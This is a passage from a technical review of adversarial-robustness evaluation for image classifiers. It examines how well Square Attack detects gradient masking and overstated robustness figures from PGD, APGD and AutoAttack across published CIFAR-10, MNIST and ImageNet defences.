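| Pang and colleagues, ordinary training | 89.48% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 0.00% | yes |
| Wang and Zhang, second network | 69.62% | 66.77% | 29.73% | 26.93% | yes |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 79.67% | 47.99% | 41.16% | 40.22% | yes |
| Zhang and Xu | 71.40% | 66.88% | 37.54% | 36.45% | yes |
| Wang and Zhang, first network | 59.09% | 64.22% | 33.61% | 29.35% | no |
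| Zhang and Wang | 64.42% | 59.12% | 37.29% | 36.64% | yes |
| Kim and Wang | 56.64% | 61.30% | 35.93% | 34.22% | no |
| Xiao and colleagues | 39.99% | 20.44% | 32.34% | 18.50% | yes |
| Pang and colleagues, adversarial training | 57.07% | 49.73% | 43.50% | 43.48% | yes |

Square Attack missed two large overestimates of robustness by APGD-CE. On Kim and Wang's network, the APGD-CE figure was at least 22 points too high, but it looked sound because APGD-CE left 56.64% accuracy and Square Attack left 61.30%. On Wang and Zhang's first network, the APGD-CE figure was almost 30 points too high, and Square Attack again left about five points more than APGD-CE.

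Moving the dividing line away from ten points makes little difference. The next most overstated result, on a network by Ding and colleagues, was 8.7 points too high, so any line between 8.7 and 13.5 points selects the same nine networks. Lowering the line to five points adds two networks, but it produces no additional warnings.

The sample is small, however. If the 28 networks were independent draws from a larger population of defences, detecting seven out of nine would be compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 40% to 97%. The absence of warnings on the 19 networks where APGD-CE is roughly right would be compatible with a false-warning rate of up to about 15%.

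The gap between the Square Attack and APGD-CE results is also a poor guide to how much APGD-CE overestimates robustness. On Wang and Zhang's second network, robust accuracy was 2.9 points lower under Square Attack than under APGD-CE, but 42.7 points lower under AutoAttack. An evaluator who dismissed the 2.9-point gap as minor and published the APGD-CE figure would have reported a robust accuracy more than twice AutoAttack's.

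These counts are partly circular because AutoAttack includes Square Attack, so every image that Square Attack breaks and APGD-CE misses adds to the overstatement that a warning is supposed to predict. Comparing APGD-CE with targeted APGD-DLR instead removes the problem. By that measure, APGD-CE overstated robustness by more than ten points on eight networks, and Square Attack gave a warning on six of them. The network by Xiao and colleagues no longer qualifies, because targeted APGD-DLR also overstates its robustness.

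### Where the fault lay

Targeted APGD-DLR left a lower robust accuracy than Square Attack on six of the seven networks with a warning. Those six networks had usable gradients, and APGD-CE fell short because of the loss it maximised or the way it searched. The exception was Xiao and colleagues' network, whose output is discontinuous.

The choice of loss explains three of the six cases. Croce and Hein also ran plain PGD, with five starts and a step size of $\epsilon/4$, on both the cross-entropy loss and the margin loss. Switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss lowered robust accuracy from 85.73% to 0.54% on Pang and colleagues' ordinarily trained network and from 56.04% to 44.41% on their adversarially trained one. The third case is the network by Atzmon and colleagues with the overscaled logits. On all three networks, PGD on the margin loss gave lower robust accuracy than Square Attack.

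On the other three, changing the loss helped much less.

| Network | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin | APGD-DLR, no target | Targeted APGD-DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Wang | 66.79% | 55.30% | 48.96% | 37.29% |
| Zhang and Xu | 71.42% | 66.61% | 49.40% | 37.54% |
| Wang and Zhang, second | 69.10% | 65.86% | 36.58% | 29.73% |

Much of the improvement here came from targeting each wrong class in turn. An untargeted attack pushes towards whichever wrong class currently scores highest, and on these networks that often failed. They are also among the networks on which PGD with cross-entropy did best with the extreme step size of $2\epsilon$, another sign that their loss surface is difficult to optimise over.

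Both misses belong with these three. On Kim and Wang's network, the step size of $2\epsilon$ lowered robust accuracy under PGD from 58.24% to 51.29%, and adding targets to APGD-DLR lowered it from 48.41% to 35.93%. Wang and Zhang's first network behaved the same way.

Square Attack therefore produced a warning on all four networks where the cause was the loss or a discontinuity, usually by a wide margin. On the five where gradient search got stuck, it produced three warnings, and its robust accuracy figure was always within 5.3 points of APGD-CE's. It also struggled on those five, leaving robust accuracy between 59% and 67%, while AutoAttack brought each below 37%. For this kind of defence, getting a warning seems to depend mostly on luck.

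### The count depends on the gradient attack

Many evaluators use plain PGD, or a different loss, instead of APGD-CE. Croce and Hein's supplementary results allow the same count for other gradient attacks on the same 28 networks. The first four attacks in the table each used 100 iterations and five starts.

| Gradient attack | Results over ten points too high | Of these, with a warning | Warnings on other networks |
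|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy, step $\epsilon/4$ | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| PGD, cross-entropy, step $2\epsilon$ | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| APGD, margin | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With an ordinary step size, plain PGD overstates robustness on one more network than APGD-CE does. That network is by Mustafa and colleagues, and Square Attack does not reveal the overstatement. With a step size of $2\epsilon$, PGD gives a lower robust accuracy than Square Attack on three networks where Square Attack's figure was previously the lower one, but PGD's figures are still at least 20 points too high on all three.

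The row for the margin matters most in practice. Attacking the margin fixes the failures that come from cross-entropy, which are the ones Square Attack detects best. The remaining failures are Xiao and colleagues' network and the five networks on which gradient search gets stuck, and Square Attack then gives no warning on those five. A Square Attack check that finds nothing should therefore be much less reassuring to an evaluator who already attacks the margin. Adding targeted runs would have exposed all five errors.

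APGD-CE was a somewhat stronger attack than plain PGD in these tests. With cross-entropy, APGD left a lower robust accuracy than the best of six PGD versions on 32 of the 43 $l_\infty$ networks. The average difference was small, with robust accuracy at 54.00% under APGD and 54.84% under the PGD version that most often did best.

The ranking may have changed since then. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) reran both attacks without tuning on newer architectures and found that plain PGD was often stronger. Most of its ImageNet results, obtained with a variant of PGD that stops early, were within one point of the AutoAttack figures on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. On models like these, Square Attack would do little to lower the robust accuracy measured with plain PGD.

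An evaluator can also compare Square Attack with the figure in the original paper, whatever attack produced it. The published figure was more than ten points above AutoAttack's for ten of the 28 networks. Square Attack went below it for five of the ten, once by only 0.13 points, and for none of the other 18. Pang and colleagues, for example, had reported 31.4% for their ordinarily trained network. That was far better than the 89.48% that APGD-CE would have suggested, and slightly below Square Attack's 35.82%, but AutoAttack reduced the figure to zero. (Some papers measured robust accuracy on only part of the test set, so small differences here mean little.)

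### The gap on ordinary networks

When a gradient attack works properly, Square Attack usually leaves a network with several points more robust accuracy than the gradient attack does. APGD-CE came within ten points of AutoAttack on 19 CIFAR-10 networks, and on 17 of them Square Attack left between 4.2 and 8.9 points more than APGD-CE, with an average of 6.3. Most of these networks use some form of adversarial training.

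The next table gives the gaps by dataset and norm, in whole percentage points.

| Dataset and norm | Networks | Square Attack minus APGD-CE | Square Attack minus AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $l_\infty$ | 17 | 4 to 9 | 6 to 14 |
| CIFAR-100, $l_\infty$ | 2 | 1 to 3 | 5 to 6 |
| CIFAR-10, $l_2$ | 5 | 8 to 11 | 10 to 12 |
| ImageNet, $l_\infty$ | 1 | 16 | 19 |
| ImageNet, $l_2$ | 1 | 15 | 18 |
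| MNIST, $l_\infty$ | 9 | −31 to −1 | 0 |

The last column shows how insensitive the check is. A gradient attack could overstate a network's robust accuracy by that many points before Square Attack's overall figure fell below the gradient attack's. The margin is about nine points on average for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, but 18 or 19 for the ImageNet networks. A weak PGD run that left 45% robust accuracy on the $l_\infty$ ImageNet network would have passed the check, although AutoAttack left only 27.6%. Comparing the attacks image by image is more sensitive.

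The wider gaps probably reflect the size of the search. An ImageNet image 224 pixels wide has 49 times as many pixel values as a CIFAR-10 image, but Square Attack had 5,000 queries for each. Square Attack is also slower under the $l_2$ norm, even on undefended networks. More queries should narrow the gap somewhat in both cases, though the table does not show by how much.

On the remaining two of the 19 networks, Square Attack was far weaker than APGD-CE. It left accuracy at 33.91% on Mustafa and colleagues' network and 71.43% on one by Chan and colleagues, where APGD-CE left 8.16% and 2.06%. The gap was even larger on an ensemble by Pang and colleagues, tested at a smaller limit of 0.02, where Square Attack left 88.55% and APGD-CE left 0.18%. The absence of a warning was correct on all three, but only because the gradient attack worked. If it had failed too, the two attacks together would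 have made a nearly defenceless network look robust.

### MNIST reverses the pattern

On MNIST, Square Attack reduced robust accuracy further than APGD-CE did on all nine networks. The difference was between 0.6 and 8.2 percentage points on eight of them. On the ninth, by Taghanaki and colleagues, robust accuracy was 30.50% under APGD-CE and 0% under Square Attack.

Square Attack gave 16 warnings on 37 CIFAR-10 and MNIST networks, and in eight of those cases the APGD-CE figure was more than ten points too high. These eight included all seven CIFAR-10 warnings but only one of the nine on MNIST, where the other eight went with smaller errors.

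The MNIST warnings were correct but much less informative about the defence. Square Attack came within 0.16 points of the full AutoAttack on every MNIST network, so the three gradient-based attacks together broke at most 16 more images out of 10,000. An evaluator who tests an MNIST network should expect a warning and look at its size. The largest of the eight smaller differences was on another network by Atzmon and colleagues, where APGD-CE left 99.10% accuracy and Square Attack left 90.86%. PGD on the margin left about 94% on that network, so the cross-entropy loss again explained at least part of the difference.

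### Related defences and an imperfect yardstick

The nine overstated CIFAR-10 results come from seven papers and are not fully independent. Pang and colleagues supplied two of the networks, and three papers that share an author supplied four more. Those four and Kim and Wang's network all fail in the same way, so the sample contains perhaps four or five different faults, and the range of 40% to 97% for the detection rate is too narrow. Square Attack would probably have looked better on a set of defences with more discontinuous components, and worse on a set with more loss surfaces that trap a search.

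AutoAttack's figure is itself only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Some of the 19 results that count as roughly right could be overstated by more than ten points if all four attacks failed together. For one of them, a network by Carmon and colleagues, later attacks had lowered AutoAttack's figure only from 59.53% to 59.38% by January 2022. But researchers have attacked that network far more than most of the others, and it is adversarially trained in the usual way, so the small drop is weak evidence about the less conventional defences.

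Croce and Hein's main tables also cover only networks that always give the same output for the same image. Square Attack was by far the weaker attack on randomised defences.

### What Square Attack adds on leaderboard models

On ordinary adversarially trained networks, Square Attack adds almost nothing to a good gradient attack. For the 17 CIFAR-10 networks above, targeted APGD-DLR alone came within 0.3 percentage points of the full AutoAttack, so the other three attacks, including Square Attack, together broke at most 30 more images out of 10,000. On the six $l_2$ networks, targeted APGD-DLR and the full AutoAttack gave identical figures.

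Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, incidentally tested this on stronger defences. Their program, AutoAE, builds a set of attacks from a pool of 11. At each step it adds the attack and number of iterations that break the most additional images per iteration. The pool contained gradient-based attacks such as APGD and FAB but not Square Attack. AutoAE built two sets using older CIFAR-10 networks, and Liu and colleagues then ran both sets unchanged on 45 leading RobustBench defences.

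AutoAE's sets matched or beat the existing ensembles, including AutoAttack, on all but one of the 45 defences. The improvements were often tiny. On the top CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy was 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.53% under AutoAE. If Square Attack broke many images that gradient attacks missed, a set without it would have left a higher robust accuracy than AutoAttack. The results of Melis and colleagues on robust networks also suggest that Square Attack breaks few such images.

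This evidence has a selection bias because RobustBench ranks models by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack. A network that masks its gradients but is vulnerable to Square Attack ranks far down the list, so a study of the top 45 will not include it. The results therefore cannot show how often Square Attack reveals that a new defence is not robust.

*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) measured Square Attack on its own against recent ImageNet models. The study ran 14 black-box attacks on nine RobustBench networks, using 5,000 images and a perturbation limit of 4/255. It recorded each attack's success rate, the share of images whose predicted class the attack changed.

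| Network | AutoAttack success | Square Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.53% | 20.58% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.84% | 16.05% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.87% | 15.09% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.01% | 8.90% |
| Swin-B | 27.14% | 8.71% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 25.95% | 8.56% |
| Swin-L | 25.98% | 8.65% |

Square Attack's success rate is about 41% of AutoAttack's on ResNet-18 and about a third of it on the four larger, more robust networks. The ratio is similar for the convolutional ConvNeXt and the transformer Swin, so the transformer architecture doesn't seem to be a special obstacle. Square Attack is a weak check on PGD for all four. On Swin-L, where AutoAttack succeeds on 26% of images, Square Attack would not expose a faulty gradient attack that succeeded on only 9%.

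Square Attack was the strongest black-box attack in this comparison on these networks when the attacks that rely on substitute networks used undefended ones. With robust substitutes, one of them, BASES, did better. It combines several substitutes and uses the target's outputs to adjust their weights. On Swin-L, its success rate was 1.26% with undefended substitutes and 12.55% with robust ones, compared with 8.65% for Square Attack. Adding an attack of this type may therefore give evaluators of large ImageNet models a more sensitive check. Such an attack follows the substitutes' gradients, so masked gradients in the target do not affect it directly.

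Some researchers skip Square Attack during development because it adds little to the accuracy loss. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) used only APGD-CE and targeted APGD for quick tests, on the grounds that these two caused most of the loss, and ran the other attacks in fuller evaluations. The later re-examination found this defence less robust than its designers had hoped. Each attack's share of the loss on an unproven defence is not good evidence that the skipped attacks are redundant, since all of the attacks may miss vulnerable images.

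### Comparisons from 2026

Several papers from 2026 test a range of models with both gradient attacks and Square Attack, and differences in their set-ups affect how much the Square Attack check can detect.

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) studies classifiers whose training is intended to make gradient attacks less effective, which is when a gradient-free check is most useful. It tests them with PGD, the two APGD attacks from AutoAttack, Square Attack, and a transfer attack that uses a substitute model with the same architecture but different training. Running Square Attack separately is sensible because AutoAttack would run it only on the images for which the other attacks had failed.

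*A Comparative Study of Adversarial Robustness in CNN and CNN-ANFIS Architectures* (2026) compares three convolutional networks with variants that include a neuro-fuzzy component, which combines a neural network with fuzzy rules. It tests them on four datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, with PGD and with Square Attack at 1,000 queries, which is a fifth of AutoAttack's budget and probably too few for adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. The paper's outline of Square Attack also describes a weaker version than the original, because it starts from the unaltered image instead of adding stripes first, and it draws each change from between $-\epsilon$ and $+\epsilon$ instead of always using the full amount. If the code follows that outline, a finding that PGD is the stronger attack only weakly supports the PGD figures.

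Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, adds a new final stage to existing adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The stage compares an image's internal features with a typical example of each class, and builds those examples partly from the network's own first guesses. A small change to the image can flip a guess and make the output jump, so the network has unhelpful gradients and discontinuities. Wang warns that a naive evaluation would make the network look more robust than it is, and proposes combining AutoAttack with attacks on several substitutes, including the original network without the new stage.

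In Croce and Hein's comparison, Square Attack did well on a discontinuous network but missed two of the five on which gradient search got stuck. Attacking the original network as a substitute addresses this weakness. The original has ordinary gradients and probably shares many vulnerabilities with the modified network, so an attack on it can find adversarial examples without searching the modified network's difficult loss surface.

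## How authors of new defences use and report the check

Researchers who propose a new defence test it themselves and choose the attack settings, whereas Croce and Hein tested other people's defences with one fixed set of attacks. These researchers often run Square Attack as one of several checks for gradient masking, and count the check as passed if a gradient attack reduces accuracy more than Square Attack does.

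### A narrow gap on CIFAR-10

Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, introduced both an attack, GAMA, and a defence, GAT. GAMA usually runs as a form of PGD that maximises

$$L=\max_{j\ne y}p_j(\hat x)-p_y(\hat x)+\lambda\,\|p(\hat x)-p(x)\|_2^2,$$

where $p$ stands for the network's class probabilities, $x$ for the original image and $\hat x$ for the altered one. The first two terms push the margin down. The third rewards any large change in the probabilities, which smooths the loss surface early in the search. On CIFAR-10, its weight $\lambda$ starts at 50 and reaches zero after 25 of the 100 steps, so the attack ends on the plain margin.

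GAT uses a related loss to train a network with a single gradient step per image, which takes much less computation than ordinary adversarial training. Single-step training often produces gradient masking, so Sriramanan and colleagues had good reason to run a gradient-free attack. The table gives robust accuracy for six ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. R-FGSM, R-MGM and FBF are other single-step methods, while PGD training and TRADES use several steps.

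| Training method | PGD, 500 steps | Square Attack | GAMA, 100 steps | Square Attack minus PGD | PGD minus GAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-FGSM | 34.17% | 43.01% | 33.87% | 8.8 | 0.3 |
| R-MGM | 45.79% | 52.87% | 44.06% | 7.1 | 1.7 |
| FBF | 46.03% | 52.46% | 43.85% | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| PGD training | 46.96% | 52.64% | 44.94% | 5.7 | 2.0 |
| TRADES | 52.16% | 54.87% | 48.95% | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| GAT | 53.08% | 53.62% | 47.76% | 0.5 | 5.3 |

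Square Attack did not lower accuracy below the PGD figure for any of the six, and Sriramanan and colleagues concluded that GAT's robustness does not come from gradient masking. But the PGD figure for GAT was at least 5.3 points too high, the largest error in the table. Accuracy under Square Attack was within 0.5 points of the level that would have revealed this error.

The last two columns run in nearly opposite directions, partly because both are calculated from the PGD figure. The pattern also suggests a more sensitive way to read the check. Square Attack's figure is six to nine points above GAMA's on all six networks, so when it is almost level with PGD's, PGD has most likely performed poorly.

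The choice of loss explains most of the error on GAT. With $\lambda$ set to zero throughout, accuracy was 48.40% under the margin loss and 52.93% under cross-entropy. Adding steps or restarts to PGD on cross-entropy made little difference. In a second test, accuracy was 53.04% after both 500 and 1,000 steps, and 1,000 restarts of a 50-step attack on 1,000 images lowered it only from 53.20% to 52.10%. Sriramanan and colleagues took the small effect of restarts as further evidence against masking. It does show that repeating the same attack would lower accuracy little further, but a single run with a better loss lowered it by several more points.

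The results on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, were similar. GAT's accuracy was 37.46% under 500-step PGD, 39.06% under Square Attack and 29.30% under GAMA. Square Attack alone would have overstated the robustness of the R-FGSM network, which kept 41.60% accuracy under that attack, more than GAT or TRADES did, but only 13.88% under PGD.

Huang and colleagues' calibrated adversarial training also produced a narrow gap between accuracy under PGD and under Square Attack. Their method learns a mask that weakens parts of each training perturbation so that the altered image still belongs to its original class. One version of their ResNet-18 had 54.9% accuracy under 100-step PGD and 56.4% under Square Attack, a gap of 1.5 points compared with 3.2 for standard adversarial training. PGD on a margin loss reduced the same version to 50.8%, marginally below the 50.9% for standard training,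 so the three-point advantage it had under 100-step PGD disappeared. Another version on a larger network kept an advantage of 1.8 points under the margin attack.

Huang and colleagues cite lower accuracy under Square Attack as evidence against masking, but they most likely meant "higher". On all 15 networks with complete figures, accuracy was higher under Square Attack than under either PGD or the margin attack. These figures pass the check as authors usually apply it, but a reader who trusted the sentence would mistake a sign of masking for evidence against it.

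### Warnings on MNIST

On MNIST, with a limit of 0.3, Square Attack gave Sriramanan and colleagues a warning on every one of the six defences.

| Training method | PGD, 500 steps | GAMA, 100 steps | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-FGSM | 85.32% | 83.64% | 84.13% |
| R-MGM | 90.56% | 88.13% | 88.89% |
| FBF | 91.37% | 87.27% | 79.66% |
| PGD training | 93.98% | 92.80% | 91.99% |
| TRADES | 93.40% | 92.74% | 92.60% |
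| GAT | 94.44% | 92.96% | 91.03% |

GAT's 3.4-point difference is unremarkable for MNIST, where Croce and Hein found warnings on all nine networks they tested. FBF's 11.7-point difference is much more serious, because FBF looked nearly as robust as the multi-step methods under PGD but was more than 12 points behind them under Square Attack.

Switching the gradient attack on GAT from cross-entropy to the margin loss lowered accuracy by less than 0.2 points, so the problem seems to have been the search rather than the loss. Restarts helped more, with 1,000 of them lowering accuracy under 50-step PGD from 95.46% to 92.20%, but this was still more than a point above the accuracy under Square Attack.

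Sriramanan and colleagues interpret these results in two ways. When discussing AutoAttack's strength on MNIST, they explain that Square Attack does better than gradient attacks where a complex loss surface masks the true gradient direction. Later they cite GAT's accuracy under Square Attack as proof that its robustness does not come from gradient masking. In their closing list of checks, they state that white-box attacks were stronger than black-box ones, and refer to the transfer attacks but not to the Square Attack results.

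A narrower claim would reconcile the two readings. GAT's 91.03% accuracy under Square Attack suggests that most of its measured robustness on MNIST is real, but it also proves that the PGD figure of 94.44% was too high, whatever the cause is called. Saying that the defence "does not mask gradients" leaves out the second finding.

Huang and colleagues also trained MNIST networks and reported up to 96.2% accuracy under 100-step PGD. Their section on black-box attacks covers only CIFAR-10, so they left out the check on MNIST, the dataset where it most often finds an error. There were already signs that PGD had not converged, since going from 20 to 100 steps lowered accuracy from 95.3% to 91.6% on a TRADES network trained with a limit of 0.4.

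### Reading the check from an AutoAttack figure

Since AutoAttack contains Square Attack, many authors report only the combined result. Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022) did this in *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* for their method DAJAT, which trains on lightly and heavily altered copies of each image and uses separate normalisation layers for each kind. On CIFAR-10, their ResNet-18 had 51.71% accuracy under GAMA, a gradient-based attack, and 51.48% under AutoAttack. From this small gap, they inferred that gradient-free attacks are not much stronger than gradient-based ones on this network.

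Every image that survives AutoAttack has survived its Square Attack, so Square Attack alone must have left accuracy of at least 51.48%, which is at most 0.23 points lower than GAMA left. The bound is this tight only because Addepalli and colleagues compared AutoAttack with a strong gradient attack. PGD with 500 steps left 55.21% on the same type of network, and the AutoAttack figure does not show whether Square Attack alone would have gone below that.

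Kulkarni and Weng (2024), who had not designed DAJAT, later reported the missing number in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*. On a DAJAT ResNet-18 with slightly higher robust accuracy, accuracy was 59.23% under Square Attack and 52.50% under AutoAttack. The 6.7-point gap is normal for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network.

Kulkarni and Weng's method, IG-Defense, adds a step to an already trained network. It runs the network on a slightly noisy copy of the image to guess the class, then runs it again with the neurons that matter little for that class switched off. With one way of ranking the neurons, accuracy was 61.76% under Square Attack and 54.81% under AutoAttack. Kulkarni and Weng took this as a sign that the gradients are useful.

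That comparison was almost certain to come out this way because AutoAttack includes Square Attack. With the same settings and repeatable outputs, AutoAttack can never leave a higher accuracy than Square Attack alone, even if all its gradient attacks fail. A valid comparison needs a gradient attack run on its own, and Kulkarni and Weng report one elsewhere in the same paper. APGD, averaged over 20 random draws, left 55.59% accuracy, 6.2 points below Square Attack. This result gives their conclusion some support, but the two figures they cite do not.

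Even the full AutoAttack overstated the robustness of an earlier form of Kulkarni and Weng's defence. This version, which lacked the added noise, kept 59.00% accuracy under AutoAttack on a WideResNet. They then added attacks computed on the original network, before the masking step, and counted an image as broken if any attack succeeded. Accuracy fell to 56.12%, exactly that of the original network, so the apparent gain of almost three points had come entirely from attacks that failed. For the final version, they use the lower accuracy under the combined attacks as their main result, which reduces the claimed gains to between one and two points on most CIFAR-10 networks.

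### CAAA and SODEF

Kulkarni and Weng also tested two earlier methods that work at test time. CAAA changes each incoming image to increase the network's confidence in its initial prediction, which is meant to counteract any attack. SODEF inserts a block that moves the image's internal features towards stable points, so that small disturbances die out. The next table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 when each method protects the DAJAT network. RayS, a decision-based attack, was run with 10,000 queries. In the last column, an image counts as broken if any of nine attacks succeeded, and six of those attacks were computed on the unprotected network.

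| Added defence | APGD | AutoAttack | Square Attack | RayS | Worst case of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 52.95% | 52.50% | 59.23% | 59.94% | 52.45% |
| CAAA | 76.64% | 75.51% | 78.51% | 60.14% | 52.45% |
| SODEF | 65.09% | 64.11% | 59.54% | 82.06% | 52.95% |
| IG-Defense | 55.59% | 54.81% | 61.76% | 85.00% | 53.36% |

Kulkarni and Weng conclude that CAAA and SODEF both mask gradients, because Square Attack and RayS "respectively" are stronger than AutoAttack. Their results support this conclusion, but they list the two attacks in the wrong order. RayS was stronger than AutoAttack by 15 points on CAAA, and Square Attack was stronger by almost five points on SODEF.

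Square Attack worked only against SODEF, and RayS only against CAAA. An evaluator who checked CAAA with Square Attack alone would have seen 78.51% robust accuracy, slightly above the gradient result, and accepted a figure at least 23 points too high. RayS gave similar results on two other base networks, where it left CAAA's accuracy 12 to 14 points lower than AutoAttack did and again failed against SODEF.

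The two attacks probably give different results on CAAA because they use different information. CAAA alters the scores but seldom the predicted class, and RayS uses only the predicted class. The RayS result with CAAA (60.14%) is almost identical to its result on the unprotected network (59.94%).

RayS broke only 0.11% of the test images with IG-Defense, compared with about a quarter without it. The random noise in the first pass may explain the drop, since this kind of attack needs consistent outputs from the model. Whatever the cause, the result is not evidence in favour of the defence.

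In the SODEF row, Square Attack alone left 59.54% accuracy, even though the ensemble that includes it left 64.11%. Kulkarni and Weng also ran a stronger version of AutoAttack with more restarts, including five for Square Attack, and it left 55.09%. If Square Attack alone also had five restarts, that would explain why it left less than the first ensemble. If it had only one, the 59.54% and 64.11% must come from different copies of the defence or from outputs that vary between runs.

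### A new architecture without a defence

Researchers who propose new architectures sometimes claim that the design also makes the network robust. In *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Alter, Lapid and Sipper (2024) studied networks that learn curves, built from short polynomial pieces, instead of single weights. They suggest that such networks might respond more smoothly to small changes in the image. Of the small, medium and large versions they tested, only the large ones were markedly more robust than conventional networks. Small and medium fully connected versions did worse than conventional networks under iterative gradient attacks.

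Most of these networks had no adversarial training, which makes the check especially important. Sriramanan and colleagues found that PGD reduced an undefended ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and Square Attack reduced it to 0.16%. If another undefended network keeps substantial accuracy at the same perturbation limit, a failed attack is the first explanation to rule out.

Alter and colleagues ran a broad set of attacks, including PGD, Square Attack, two other score-based attacks and AutoAttack. They ran PGD on the full test sets but the black-box attacks on only 1,000 random images. They could also have reported PGD on those 1,000 images without running any more attacks, which would have removed most of the sampling error from the comparison.

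The query budget was at most 3,000 on the colour datasets (CIFAR-10, street-view house numbers and ImageNet) and at most 5,000 on the greyscale ones (MNIST and two similar datasets), although colour images are harder to search because they have more values. On ImageNet, memory limits forced Alter and colleagues to use 224-pixel images for the small networks and 112-pixel images for the large ones. An attacker has a quarter as many pixels to change on the large networks, which could make them look more robust than the small ones for reasons unrelated to the architecture.

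They also trained Kolmogorov-Arnold and conventional networks on PGD examples from CIFAR-10 and a set of handwritten Japanese characters, then repeated all the attacks. This tests the architecture more fairly, because both kinds of network then have enough robustness to compare.

### Details that readers need and often lack

The five papers differ in what they disclose about the check.

| Paper | Square Attack queries | Images | Compared with | Authors' conclusion |
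|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sriramanan and colleagues | not given with the results | more than 1,000, probably full test sets | 500-step PGD | no masking in GAT |
| Huang and colleagues | 5,000 | CIFAR-10 test set | PGD with 20 and 100 steps, margin attack | no masking |
| Addepalli and colleagues | only as part of AutoAttack | not given with the check | GAMA | no masking in DAJAT |
| Kulkarni and Weng | not given with the results | 10,000 | AutoAttack | masking in CAAA and SODEF, none in IG-Defense |
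| Alter and colleagues | at most 5,000 (greyscale) or 3,000 (colour) | 1,000 | PGD with 30 or 40 steps, on full test sets | large networks more robust |

Sriramanan and colleagues list the step size, number of iterations and number of samples for SPSA, their other gradient-free attack, but give no query budget for Square Attack in the same section. They may have used a library default, but a reader cannot confirm an assumed budget of 5,000 queries. They used Square Attack for all defences because it was the stronger of the two on GAT, leaving 53.62% accuracy compared with 56.59% for SPSA.

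Several papers also count a transfer attack as the black-box part of the check. On GAT's CIFAR-10 network, a seven-step PGD attack computed on another ResNet-18 reduced accuracy from 80.49% to 79.25%. Addepalli and colleagues used a one-step transfer attack, which reduced DAJAT's accuracy from 88.64% to 87.19%. Both teams concluded that the gradients were reliable because white-box attacks reduced accuracy further. Almost any white-box attack, even a badly broken one, would beat these transfer attacks, so the comparison is very unlikely to reveal a fault.

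Clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered images, helps identify which network was tested, and in a few papers the figures do not match. Sriramanan and colleagues list the R-FGSM network for CIFAR-10 with 89.24% clean accuracy beside the PGD results and 89.66% beside the Square Attack results, so the two attacks may have run on different copies. Kulkarni and Weng give SODEF's clean accuracy as 84.86% in one place and 84.44% in another. Addepalli and colleagues label one set of PGD results as ResNet-18, but the clean accuracies are those of their much larger WideResNet. None of these discrepancies changes a conclusion here, but in a close comparison, such as the 0.5-point difference for GAT, a change of network could decide whether the check passes.

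### Authors as their own examiners

In these papers, authors always concluded that their own defence did not mask gradients, and they reported masking only in other people's defences. Kulkarni and Weng applied the same tests to all the methods they compared, and the evidence against CAAA and SODEF is strong, so the pattern is not a sign of bad faith. But authors decide which black-box attack to run, how long to run it and when to stop testing. Those who find signs of masking in their own defence have good reason to keep working on it, or to drop it, before submitting a paper.

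Published checks are therefore a selective sample. If 20 teams each test a new defence and 15 abandon theirs after a warning, the literature may contain five passes and no failures. The pass rate among published defences cannot show how often defences fail the check in practice, or how many passed after several attempts with different settings.

Some papers do report variants of their defence that failed. Addepalli and colleagues normally raise the perturbation limit gradually during training. When they fixed it at 8/255 from the start, a large CIFAR-10 network ended with 31.01% accuracy under GAMA, compared with 56.98% for the gradual version. They attribute the drop to gradient masking, which kept the weak two-step training attack from finding useful examples. They noticed the problem when they ran 20-step PGD, because accuracy on attacked images fell suddenly after epoch 87 while clean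 accuracy rose. Running Square Attack on that network would have been a useful test of the check itself, because the right answer was already known.

The passes are also not all independent. Addepalli and Babu worked on both GAT and DAJAT, and both papers use GAMA as the main strong attack. Kulkarni and Weng then built several of their tests on networks from the same group. A practice such as treating a transfer attack as a gradient-free check can spread through related papers without anyone testing whether it would catch a faulty defence.

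## When Square Attack also reports too much robustness

In Croce and Hein's comparison of 49 deterministic networks, Square Attack missed two large errors by the gradient attack, both on networks where its search got stuck. It can overestimate robustness by much more when the scores it compares change from one query to the next, a defence deliberately alters them, or rounding erases the differences between them. If PGD also fails on such a network, the two high robustness figures can seem to confirm each other.

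### Comparing noisy scores

Square Attack keeps a new square only if the margin falls, so every step depends on comparing two scores. Suppose, with invented figures, that the current picture has a true margin of 1.00, a new square lowers it to 0.95, and each query adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.10. One pair of queries might return 0.93 for the current picture and 1.02 for the better one, and the attack would then discard a good step. The chance of this is

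$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{0.05}{0.10\sqrt2}\right)\approx36\%,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A square that raises the margin by 0.05 has the same 36% chance of looking like an improvement.

A score that is low by chance keeps hindering the attack, because later pictures must score below it to be accepted. If the current picture scored 0.80 by chance, a new picture with a true margin of 0.95 has only a 7% chance of scoring lower. Noise can also produce a false success, in which the attack stops because one query returned the wrong class for a picture that the network usually classifies correctly.

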